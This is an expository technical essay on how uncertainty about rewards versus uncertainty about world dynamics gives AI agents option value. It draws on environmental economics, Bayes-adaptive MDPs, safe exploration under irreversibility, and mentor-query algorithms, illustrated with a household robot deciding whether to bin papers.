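# Reward uncertainty and world-model uncertainty as sources of option value in AI agents

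## Option value and the two things an agent can be unsure about

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a later choice open instead of committing now. Economists developed the version used here in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to log an old forest. The same reasoning applies to an artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Such an agent can have two reasons to delay committing. It may not know how the world will respond to its actions, or it may not know what it should be achieving, perhaps because its designers could not write down exactly what they wanted. Either kind of uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile, and in a simple case the value of waiting is calculated the same way for both.

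### States, actions and beliefs

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with four parts. The states are the possible situations, and the actions are what the agent can do. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The reward function scores states or actions and represents what the agent should achieve. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

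That calculation needs both functions. An agent that doesn't know one of them has to work with a belief, meaning probabilities assigned to the possibilities it can't rule out, and it revises the belief as evidence comes in. An agent has world-model uncertainty if it knows its reward function but is unsure of the dynamics, and reward uncertainty if it knows the dynamics but is unsure which reward function is the true one. Most real agents presumably have some of each, but defining them separately lets us ask what each contributes.

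An action is irreversible when no policy leads back from its result to the state before it. On this definition, irreversibility depends only on the dynamics, so shredding a document can be irreversible whether or not anyone minds. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description, since an afternoon of tennis never comes back, and that many harms people call irreversible are only expensive to reverse. An MDP avoids the first problem if its states leave out the date, so that a desk cleared on Monday and restored on Tuesday counts as restored, but someone still has to decide which differences between states matter.

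### The argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Under conventional cost-benefit analysis, a project is worth doing if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in certain important cases, uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy would restrict the activity somewhat. Their example, as Sunstein recounts it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for wilderness recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Logging is practically irreversible, and the authorities don't yet know what the forest will be worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an analyst should reduce the expected benefits of the irreversible choice to reflect the "loss of options" it causes.

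Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied the same kind of problem in the same year. The name "irreversibility effect" comes from a companion paper by Henry. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, define the effect as a rational agent taking a less irreversible position today when it expects more information before its future choices. They tested this by giving people a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision, and report that the subjects' choices strongly support the prediction.

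The argument requires three conditions, which Fisher later listed in a passage that Sunstein quotes. The future costs and benefits of the alternatives must be uncertain, time may resolve or reduce that uncertainty, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. The reversible alternative then has extra value.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a version of the reasoning in which it is easy to see where the extra value comes from. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. The planner knows the first period's benefits but not the second's. If the planner develops at once, nothing remains to decide later, so later news about the land's value changes nothing. If the planner leaves the land alone, the second decision is still to come, and there are two cases. A planner who will learn nothing must compare the average value of preserving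 with the average value of developing, and take the larger. A planner who will learn the truth can take the better course in each possible situation. The gain from learning is therefore

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E stands for the expected value and both terms refer to second-period benefits. This quantity is never negative, because an average of best choices cannot fall below the best of the averages. It raises the value of leaving the land alone and leaves the value of immediate development where it was.

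Fisher and Hanemann estimate option value in a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in a remote mountain region of Mexico. Breeders might be able to use it to develop a cheaper crop if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assume a one-in-four chance that preservation would bring any benefit, which puts its expected future benefits at $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. Although the expected benefits of development are much larger, the option value is still $0.328 billion. The planner should preserve the habitat unless the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the coming research would develop it for any excess.

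None of this requires the planner to be risk-averse, which means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability. As Fisher and Hanemann stress, the argument uses only expected values. An older concept in environmental economics, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, distinguishes the two and notes that the Arrow-Fisher-Henry quantity arises with or without risk aversion. The distinction also matters for artificial agents, because a risk-averse agent may refuse to act even when it would learn nothing by waiting.

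Fisher and Hanemann prove the result for all-or-nothing choices, but it is less certain for a planner who can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised but fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The argument also does not always favour doing less. In Sunstein's main case, climate change, warming may be irreversible, but much of the spending to prevent it is irreversible too, and the three ingredients alone cannot show which to put off. Option value can also be modest. The OECD chapter cites work by Bulte and colleagues on tropical forest in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest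 of the world.

### A robot and a bin

For example, a household robot can put a stack of papers in a bin, which is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. It can also wait one period, which reduces the payoff by 2 if it then bins the papers. Leaving them on the desk for good is worth 0.

| Course of action | If binning is good (0.8) | If binning is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
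|---|---|---|---|
| Bin now | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, then choose | +8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then bin | +8 | −32 | 0 |
| Never bin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under conventional analysis, which compares the first row with the last, the robot throws the papers away immediately. It does much better if it waits to learn more first.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two measures of this advantage that economists had tended to confuse. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, here 6.4 − 0 = 6.4. It is the gross gain from being able to use later information, provided the robot has not yet taken the irreversible step. The other measure, from Dixit and Pindyck's work on business investment, is the best the robot can do if it may act now or later and learn in between, minus the best it can do if it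 must decide now or never. That is 6.4 − 2 = 4.4, the net gain from waiting. Any number given below for "option value" is this net gain. Other sources use these terms differently, and the OECD chapter calls the net gain quasi-option value, while Fisher and Hanemann call the gross gain "option value".

The value of information is a third idea. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, and Fisher and Hanemann warn against equating it with quasi-option value. A robot with no prospect of learning would bin the papers and expect 2. A robot that will learn after one period expects 6.4, so the information is worth 4.4 to it. (If the answer came immediately, the robot could expect 8, and the information would be worth 6.) Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information, because it is conditional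 on the agent having waited, even where waiting is a mistake. Suppose that delay reduces the payoff from binning the papers by 8 instead of 2. Waiting to learn is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and waiting without learning is still worth 0, so the quasi-option value is 1.6. But the robot should bin the papers now and take its 2, so the value of information and the net gain from waiting are both zero.

A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't justify waiting until one has compared it with what waiting gives up. Traeger's exact rule is that acting now is strictly better only if its ordinary net value (2 in the original example) exceeds the quasi-option value plus a "simple" option value, which is the gain from being able to act later even without learning anything. In the bin example the simple option value is zero, because the delay cancels the whole expected profit of 2. Bernanke's (1980)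 *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* argues that a firm should commit to an investment only when the cost of deferring exceeds the value of the information it would gain. By deferring, the robot loses 2 in the eight cases out of ten where it ends up binning the papers, or 1.6 on average. The information lets it avoid a loss of 30 in the other two, or 6 on average. The difference is again 4.4. The size of the benefit, +10, doesn't affect that difference, provided that binning now is worth more than never binning.

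The example also shows why the argument needs all three ingredients.

- **Without uncertainty**, if binning is certainly good, the robot gets 10 now or 8 later and should not wait. If it is certainly bad, the robot leaves the papers alone and has nothing to find out.
- **Without learning**, waiting is worth 0 and binning now is worth 2. The OECD chapter makes the same point about forests: if nothing can resolve the ignorance, delay gains nothing.
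- **Without irreversibility**, the robot can bin the papers now, see what happens, and take them back at no loss if it was wrong. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats the 6.4 from waiting. Information is still useful to the robot, but it can now use the information after acting as well as before.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the agent might never learn the answer. If the answer has only a one-in-three chance of arriving, waiting is worth about 2.1, still slightly more than binning at once.

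### The same numbers under two readings

The example has not yet specified what the robot is unsure about. Suppose first that the robot knows binning the papers is irreversible, because a shredder empties the bin within a minute, but does not know whether the owner wants them. The owner probably sees the papers as clutter and would be glad of a clear desk (+10), but they may be the only copy of something important (−30). The robot then knows the dynamics completely and is unsure only which of two reward functions is correct.

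In a second reading, the owner certainly wants both the papers and a clear desk, but the robot does not know whether the bin is final. It is probably a holding bin from which anyone can recover the papers when the owner needs them, so the owner gets the clear desk and keeps the papers (+10). But it may feed the shredder (−30). The robot knows the reward function but is unsure which of two transition functions is correct. Its chance to undo the act does not change the calculation, because it could take the papers back only if the bin is a holding bin, and then it would have no reason to.

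The figures in the table, the quasi-option value of 6.4, and the net gain of 4.4 are therefore all the same under both readings. The economists' models do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. Traeger's single random variable can represent the value of an ecosystem, which is closer to a question about goals, or the importance of particular climate functions, which is closer to a question about how the world works. Fisher and Hanemann likewise combine two uncertainties about the corn in one variable, although other economists do separate uncertain demand from uncertain supply. When the answer will arrive by itself, combining the two kinds of uncertainty does not change whether the agent should wait.

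The readings come apart over where the answer comes from. Evidence about the owner settles the first doubt: the robot can ask, or watch which papers the owner files and which go straight into the recycling. No amount of experiment with the shredder would help. Testing the bin settles the second. The robot can drop in a blank sheet and see whether it is still there an hour later, and it would learn nothing relevant from a long study of the owner's tastes. (The owner might happen to know how the bin works, but would then be a witness to the dynamics.)

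This difference can remove the reason to wait. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns does not depend on whether the planner develops the land, and they call this assumption very important. It is reasonable in the first reading, because the owner can answer a question while the papers are still on the desk. In the second reading, it holds only if a harmless test exists. If the bin treats a blank sheet differently from a full stack, the robot can find out what happens to the papers only by putting them in. It then learns nothing by waiting, so the value of waiting drops from 6.4 to 0 and the robot does best to bin the papers now. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, with the release of genetically modified organisms as the example.

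The source of the doubt also matters if a designer tries to build in caution with an impact penalty, a term subtracted from reward to discourage large or irreversible changes. Suppose the penalty is 10 for any act that nobody can undo. In the second reading, a test that shows the papers to be recoverable also removes the penalty, so the robot waits, tests, bins the papers when it is safe to do so, and collects the full 6.4. In the first reading, shredding is irreversible even if the owner tells the robot that the papers are rubbish. The penalty still applies and reduces the payoff from 8 to −2, so the robot never shreds the papers and the whole 6.4 is lost. Anyone who adds such a penalty has to ask which of the agent's doubts it is meant to cover, and whether resolving that doubt will remove the penalty.

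## Option value from not knowing how the world works

In the second reading of the bin example, the robot knows what the owner wants but not whether putting something in the bin is final. The table used a hand-written list of the robot's courses of action and a fixed time for it to learn the answer. A real agent has to work out both for itself, because what it learns about the dynamics depends on where it goes and what it tries. The standard model for this problem is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which treats the agent's belief about the dynamics as part of the state.

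### Planning with a belief about the dynamics

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a model, credited to Duff, in which the agent knows the states, actions and reward function but not the transition probabilities. For every state s and action a, the agent keeps a count for each possible next state. The starting counts express its prior beliefs. It estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ by dividing the count for s′ by the total of the counts for s and a.

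Each time the agent acts, it sees where it ends up and adds one to the matching count. Suppose a robot starts with a count of one for "the drawer opens" and one for "the drawer sticks". It estimates a probability of 1/2 that the drawer will open. If the drawer opens, the counts become two and one and the estimate rises to 2/3. A second success makes it 3/4. (The counts describe a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to spread probability over possible transition functions, and for this distribution Bayes' rule amounts to adding one.)

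The agent then plans in a larger MDP. Each of its states, called a hyper-state, is a pair (s, φ), where s is the physical state and φ is the full set of counts. From (s, φ), action a leads to (s′, φ′) with the estimated probability of s′, where φ′ is φ with one count increased. The agent knows these new dynamics completely, even though it doesn't know the original ones. It can therefore solve the larger problem with the usual Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and later value:

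V(s, φ) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, φ, a) V(s′, φ′) ].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same equation for a belief of any form. P is then the average of the possible transition functions, weighted by the belief, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief.

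In the bin example, the robot's belief is a single number, its 0.8 probability that the bin is only a holding bin. Testing the bin with a blank sheet leads to one of two hyper-states, in which the robot is sure either that binning the papers is safe or that the bin is a shredder. Weighting the values of these hyper-states by the belief gives the 6.4 in the earlier table, and the maximum in the equation selects the test over binning the papers now.

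That calculation includes the net gain of 4.4 from waiting, without any added bonus for caution or penalty for irreversibility. The gain comes from the φ′ on the right-hand side. The equation values each next state under the belief the agent will hold by then, so the plan can take one action after good news and another after bad news.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) write that the optimal policy must "plan through its own learning". Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward or spend energy to reach a nearby bush, which has better food 10% of the time. (Strictly, the caterpillar is uncertain about a reward, but it can observe that reward by eating.) If it is patient enough, it should check the bush, because it can stay if it finds better food and otherwise return to the weed for good. If it discounts the future heavily,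 it should eat on the weed without checking the bush. A Bayes-optimal agent, which solves the equation exactly, explores only when it expects to gain from doing so.

Exact solutions are rarely possible. With |S| physical states, up to |S|^t hyper-states are reachable after t steps, so ten states and twenty steps can give 10^20. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to solve the "mean MDP". The agent averages the possible models under its current belief, plans as if that belief will never change, and updates it only between plans. This removes the option value. A robot that expects to remain 80% sure whatever happens treats a test as only a delay, so it throws the papers away immediately.

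Common learning algorithms leave out the value of information, so designers often add a reward for novelty or surprise. Lidayan and colleagues interpret many such bonuses as substitutes for that value. These substitutes can fail. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may keep watching a television that changes channels at random, because each change surprises it, even though it learns nothing useful.

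### Learning by acting, and where it stops

An agent with world-model uncertainty can learn without a teacher, because it observes the dynamics with every step it takes. A robot that opens a drawer to put papers away also finds out whether the drawer sticks. If the agent can always return to its earlier state, it can try everything and lose only time to its mistakes.

Researchers call an MDP communicating if some policy leads from any state to any other. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) explains that an agent in such an MDP can always undo its mistakes, whereas an irreversible decision generally makes the problem "multichain", meaning that the agent may end up permanently in one of several separate regions, some better than others. For example, a rover that descends a steep slope into a crater may be unable to climb back out. It can still learn about the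 crater floor, but it can no longer use what it knows about the plain above.

Learning can also stop because the agent is too cautious. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives an example with two possible models. The agent can repeat a safe action that gives a modest reward at every step, or take a probing route that leads to a larger reward under the good model and to nothing under the bad one. It judges an action by a low quantile of the action's possible values instead of their average, so if the chance of getting nothing is large enough, it values the probing route at zero and chooses the safe action. The safe action's result is equally likely under both models, so the agent's belief doesn't change and it makes the same choice at every later step, even if the good model is true.

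### Why averaging the dynamics gives wrong answers

The mean MDP has a second fault, which arises even when the agent has no chance to adapt. Suppose a robot must pass through the same door twice to earn a reward of 1, and it can't change its plan on the way. The door either always works or never works, each with probability 0.5. The plan earns 1 if the door works and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.5.

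Averaging the two transition functions gives a model in which the door opens with probability 0.5 on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. Two passes then succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If someone offers the robot a guaranteed 0.4 instead, it should refuse, but a robot that plans with the averaged model will accept.

The Bayes-adaptive calculation gives the right answer because it updates the belief after the first pass. The first pass succeeds with probability 0.5, and after a success the second is certain. The averaged model loses this connection between the two attempts. A plan's value depends on products of transition probabilities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. (Averaging reward functions does no such harm to a fixed plan, because rewards are only added up.)

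Averaging can also make a plan look too good. If the robot needs to pass through the door only once but may try ten times, the true chance of success is still 0.5, because the door may be permanently stuck. The averaged model gives more than 0.999, because it treats each try as an independent chance. Overestimating success is the dangerous error when the robot needs the door to get home. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example with two equally likely models in which a policy is unsafe, although it is safe in the average of the two.

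Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that the averaged model gives the correct value if a correction is added to the reward for each state and action. The correction is the covariance, under the belief, between the probability of reaching each next state and the value of being there, summed over next states. At the first door it is 0.25, because the models in which the robot gets through are exactly those in which it will get through again. At the second door it is zero. Adding 0.25 to the averaged model's 0.25 gives the true value of 0.5. The correction depends on the policy and on its value in every possible model, so it explains the error but doesn't provide an easy way to avoid it.

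### How errors in the two functions grow

Even an agent that has settled on a single model will have some of the numbers wrong. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far this can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of any state, and ε_T the largest total error in next-state probabilities, which means that at most half of ε_T goes to the wrong states at each step. The error in value is then at most

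ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so the reward term grows linearly with the horizon and the dynamics term quadratically. For an undiscounted task of H steps, the bound is ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4. The dynamics term grows faster because a transition error can put the agent in the wrong state for all the remaining steps, while a reward error counts only once per visit.

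Lobel and Parr show that this classic bound is too pessimistic over long horizons, because it adds newly misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. They derive the tightest possible bound. The table applies both bounds to an error of 0.01 in one function at a time.

| Steps (and highest possible return) | Reward error | Dynamics error, classic bound | Dynamics error, tight bound |
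|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,498 | 801 |

At 1,000 steps, the classic bound is uninformative because it exceeds the highest possible return. Even the tight bound is 80 times the bound for the reward error. Lobel and Parr prove that it is tight using two models of a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In one model, the agent stays in that state forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. Overlooking a chance of something irreversible is therefore the most harmful small error in a model of the world.

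*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the classic bound that reward error is not severe compared with model error, and notes that some methods therefore simulate fewer than about ten steps ahead. This holds when the two errors are similar in size. But a reward error of 0.01 and a probability error of 0.01 measure different things, and a designer who writes down the wrong goal may have made a reward error close to 1. With an error that large, the bound allows the policy's value to be completely wrong at any horizon.

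Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two errors for systems that learn both functions from data and then train a policy on simulated experience. They extend an earlier bound by Asadi and colleagues, which assumed that the true reward was available. The dynamics are deterministic, and the dynamics error ε_dyn is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. Their bound on the error in return is

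ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γ L_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f(1 + L_π))].

Here L_f, L_r and L_π are Lipschitz constants, which limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change as their inputs change. The coefficient of the reward error is the same as before, but the coefficient of the dynamics error now depends on how the world responds to small differences. If L_f(1 + L_π) equals 1, the dynamics coefficient again grows with the square of the effective horizon. If L_f(1 + L_π) is well below 1, small deviations die out and the dynamics coefficient grows only in proportion to the horizon, as the reward coefficient does.

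The bound requires γ L_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, and Timor and colleagues leave open the case where it is not. Irreversible events tend to fall into that case. A rover one centimetre from the edge of a cliff and a rover one centimetre over it end up far apart, so L_f is very large there. The inequality held in all 525 configurations that Timor and colleagues tested, but it was usually loose, with a median ratio of bound to actual error of about 65. They also use the bound to divide a data budget between observations of transitions and judgements of reward, giving more to transitions when the dynamics coefficient is larger.

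### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel mainly studied how a robot can explore when it may get stuck. They objected that most physical systems would break before exploring much under the methods of the time, which assumed that any state could be reached from any other. They proposed limiting exploration to policies that would probably leave the robot able to return to its starting state.

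Under their definition, a policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the robot at a random time, a return policy brings it back from wherever it is to its starting state with probability at least δ. That probability averages over both chance and the robot's belief about the dynamics. Because the definition doesn't refer to reward, it sets a fixed limit on the risk of being stranded, whereas an option-value calculation would weigh that risk against what the robot might gain.

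Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires one return policy that works well enough across the robot's whole belief about which world it is in. Requiring only that some way back exists in each possible world isn't enough. If one route leads back in half of the possible worlds and another in the rest, a robot that can't tell which world it is in doesn't know which route to take. Labeling certain states or actions unsafe and forbidding them also fails, because the same action can belong to a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the robot repeats it.

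Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the averaged dynamics but subtract a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain, and they prove that this calculation never overstates the chance of getting home. As a result, the robot sometimes refuses moves that are safe enough.

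In the first experiment, a robot explores a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. In one layout, the robot could return after moving east if an unseen square had any of four of the five possible heights. With δ set to 1, the robot does not move east, however much it would discover, but with a lower δ it does. In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of the map the robot uncovered, because robots without it soon trapped themselves.

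The second experiment used real terrain data to simulate a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured progress by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in its map.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
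| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the averaged dynamics, without the penalty, did just as badly, which is a practical example of the door problem. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later gave similar guarantees that the agent can return, with less computation, for deterministic worlds where the agent starts from a set of states it knows to be safe.

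### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The robot can't always reverse its actions, and its prior belief may be wrong. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. A Bayesian agent can still maximise its expected reward under its prior, but no algorithm can guarantee a good result in both possible worlds. The bin that treats a blank sheet differently from a full stack posed the same kind of problem.

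The proposed remedy is a mentor who, when asked, shows the agent what they would do in the current state. This restores the harmless test, since the agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. The aim is for the agent to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Researchers measure the shortfall by regret, which here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven therefore keeps accumulating regret. Many earlier guarantees covered only the agent's performance in the states it had reached, so an agent would count as successful once it was in Hell.

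Being able to ask a mentor for help does not guarantee that an agent can avoid catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe over T steps. It proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into more regions than the agent has questions, and the right action in one region reveals nothing about the right action in another. The agent therefore has to guess in most regions, and the small risks add up.

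Both papers avoid this result with further assumptions:

- **Local generalisation.** What the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar state, and the agent can measure how similar two states are.
- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows, and the class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is permanent. For some classes, the next state must also not be too predictable.

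The algorithm follows its current estimate of the mentor's policy unless the state is too far from any in which it has observed the mentor take the proposed action, in which case it queries the mentor. It also queries the mentor at random occasionally to improve its estimate. For the agent that only avoids catastrophe, total regret shrinks towards zero as T grows, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to total reward in MDPs with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states. Regret and the number of queries then both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their per-step averages approach zero as T grows.

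The agent may take a very long time to reach the point where it rarely asks questions. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that rate gives about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has, and it assumes the agent observes the full state. Earlier work by Kosoy needs no measure of similarity and can eventually outperform the mentor, but it assumes finitely many states and hypotheses and a mentor who takes only safe actions.

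The agent in these results never observes its reward. It copies the mentor, and the bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. The mentor's answers therefore make up for the agent's ignorance of both the goal and the dynamics, and we can't tell from the guarantee how much help the agent needed with each. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. It proves two impossibility results on the necessity and limits of caution, and gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret falls to zero when the situations the agent meets come from a fixed distribution.

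## Option value from not knowing the goal, and when it vanishes

In the first reading of the bin example, the robot knows that the bin is a shredder but not whether the owner wants the papers, so its doubt is about the reward function. An agent learns about the dynamics with every step, but it learns about the reward function only if something it observes depends on which reward function is true. If nothing does, the option value disappears, and the agent should behave as if it had no doubt.

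### Why the uncertainty averages out

Let R(s) be the unknown reward for being in state s, and let R̄(s) be its average under the agent's belief. For any policy, with s_t as the state at step t,

E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ] = Σ γ^t E[ R(s_t) ]

= Σ γ^t E[ R̄(s_t) ].

The left side is the policy's expected return under the belief. The last expression is the return it would earn if the mean reward R̄ were the true reward function. The first step splits the average of a sum into a sum of averages. The second step requires the agent's route to be independent of which reward function is true, so that being in a state gives no evidence about its reward. Because the equality holds for every policy, the best policy under the belief is also the best policy for the mean reward.

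Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for known dynamics and finitely many states. The proof uses the fact that a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight is how often the agent expects to visit a state, discounted over time, and depends only on the policy and the dynamics. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended the result to infinite sets of states in *Supervised Reward Inference*, and used it to justify training a network to predict the mean reward and then planning with that prediction alone.

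In the bin example, the mean reward for shredding the papers is 2, so a robot that is 80% sure the papers are rubbish will do the same thing as a robot that is certain shredding them is worth 2. Apart from computing the mean, planning under a fixed belief about the reward is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. Averaging doesn't work for unknown dynamics, as the door example showed.

The result still holds if the agent is also unsure of the dynamics, even if it learns about them along the way, provided that its beliefs about the dynamics and the goal are independent. If they are linked, the second step of the proof fails. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in a law firm, where the bin is a shredder and the papers matter, or in a café, where the bin only holds the papers and they don't matter. Binning them is worth −30 in the law firm and +10 in the café, or −10 on average. A robot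 that averages its two beliefs separately calculates that shredding is worth −10 on average and a holding bin is worth +10 either way, so binning the papers is worth 0. This ignores the link between shredders and important papers. Because of that link, testing the bin would also provide evidence about the goal.

### What a chance to learn is worth

Now suppose that the agent will learn the true reward function before it has to choose a policy. It can then use the best policy for whichever reward function turns out to be true. Writing V(π, R) for the return of policy π when R is true, the gain is

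E[ max over π of V(π, R) ] − max over π of E[ V(π, R) ].

This is Fisher and Hanemann's formula for the planner with a tract of wild land, with whole policies replacing "preserve" and "develop". The second term is the best return under the mean reward. In the bin example, the gain is the 6 found earlier if the answer comes immediately, or 4.4 after subtracting the loss from waiting.

The gain is zero if a single policy is best under every reward function that the agent thinks possible. If a robot knows that its owner wants a clear desk and is unsure only how much, it gains nothing by waiting to find out. An agent can therefore be very uncertain about its goal and still have no option value. Ramachandran and Amir measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward, and show that planning with the mean reward minimizes the expected shortfall. This minimum equals the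 gain in the formula above.

Real evidence is usually noisy, so it shifts the mean reward without revealing the true one. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) work out the value of such evidence in a small example. A controller moves along a line with a known reward at one end and an uncertain reward at the other. It receives noisy readings of the uncertain reward at fixed times, and its objective penalizes both time and effort. It knows its own dynamics, which are deterministic.

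The value of one more reading is the expected value of the better option after the reading, minus the value of the better option now. If the readings have noise σ and the controller has already taken j of them, this value is at most σ / √(2πj(j + 1)), which it reaches when the two options look equally good. With σ = 0.5, a second reading is worth up to 0.14 but a ninth only about 0.024. Waiting for each new reading lowers the payoff by 0.05, and reaching the chosen reward lowers it by at most about 0.025. Wang and colleagues prove that the controller can ignore every reading after the eighth.

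In the simulations, the controller delayed most when the two rewards were close and the penalty for waiting was small. When a reading strongly favoured the uncertain reward, the controller went straight to it, but when a reading mildly favoured the known reward, it drifted that way and put off the final decision. In another experiment, readings were sharper near the uncertain reward, and the controller sometimes moved towards that end to get a sharper reading while its estimate still favoured the other. All the delay comes from reward uncertainty, since the controller had nothing to learn about its own movement.

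### Where evidence about the goal comes from

An agent can get evidence about its reward function from reward signals, messages or human behaviour. Some agents get none, including any that learn during training and then work without feedback. For these agents, being uncertain about the reward is equivalent to knowing that it is the mean reward, so the uncertainty gives them no option value.

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes a reward after each action. An unknown reward is then much like an unknown transition, because the agent can learn about either by acting. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) describes how to calculate the value of the information gained by trying an action. Learning an action's true value helps only if it changes the agent's choice, either because another action turns out to be better than the one currently ranked first, or because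 the one ranked first turns out to be worse than the one ranked second. The agent compares the expected gain from this information with what it gives up by not taking the top-ranked action.

But if an agent gets a reward signal only after it takes an irreversible action, that signal gives it no reason to wait before acting. For example, a robot that sees its reward drop by 30 as it starts shredding a stack of paper can use what it learned only on the next stack.

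*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that see a reward only if they query it, where each query reduces their return. It estimates the value of a query by comparing the returns of an agent that knows the reward and one that doesn't. If every route passes through a state, the agent should never query that state's reward, because the reward adds the same amount to every plan.

Messages are better suited to irreversible choices, because they can arrive before the act. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant weigh the value of each question against acting at once. With enough samples of possible actions, a question is never worth less than acting immediately, before one subtracts the cost of asking. The answer doesn't have to be perfect. If the robot asks a housemate who is right nine times out of ten, and the delay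 still costs 2, waiting is worth 5.12, compared with 6.4 for a perfect answer and 2 for binning the papers now. (In the off-switch game, a model of a robot that may let a human switch it off, the human's decision serves as the message.)

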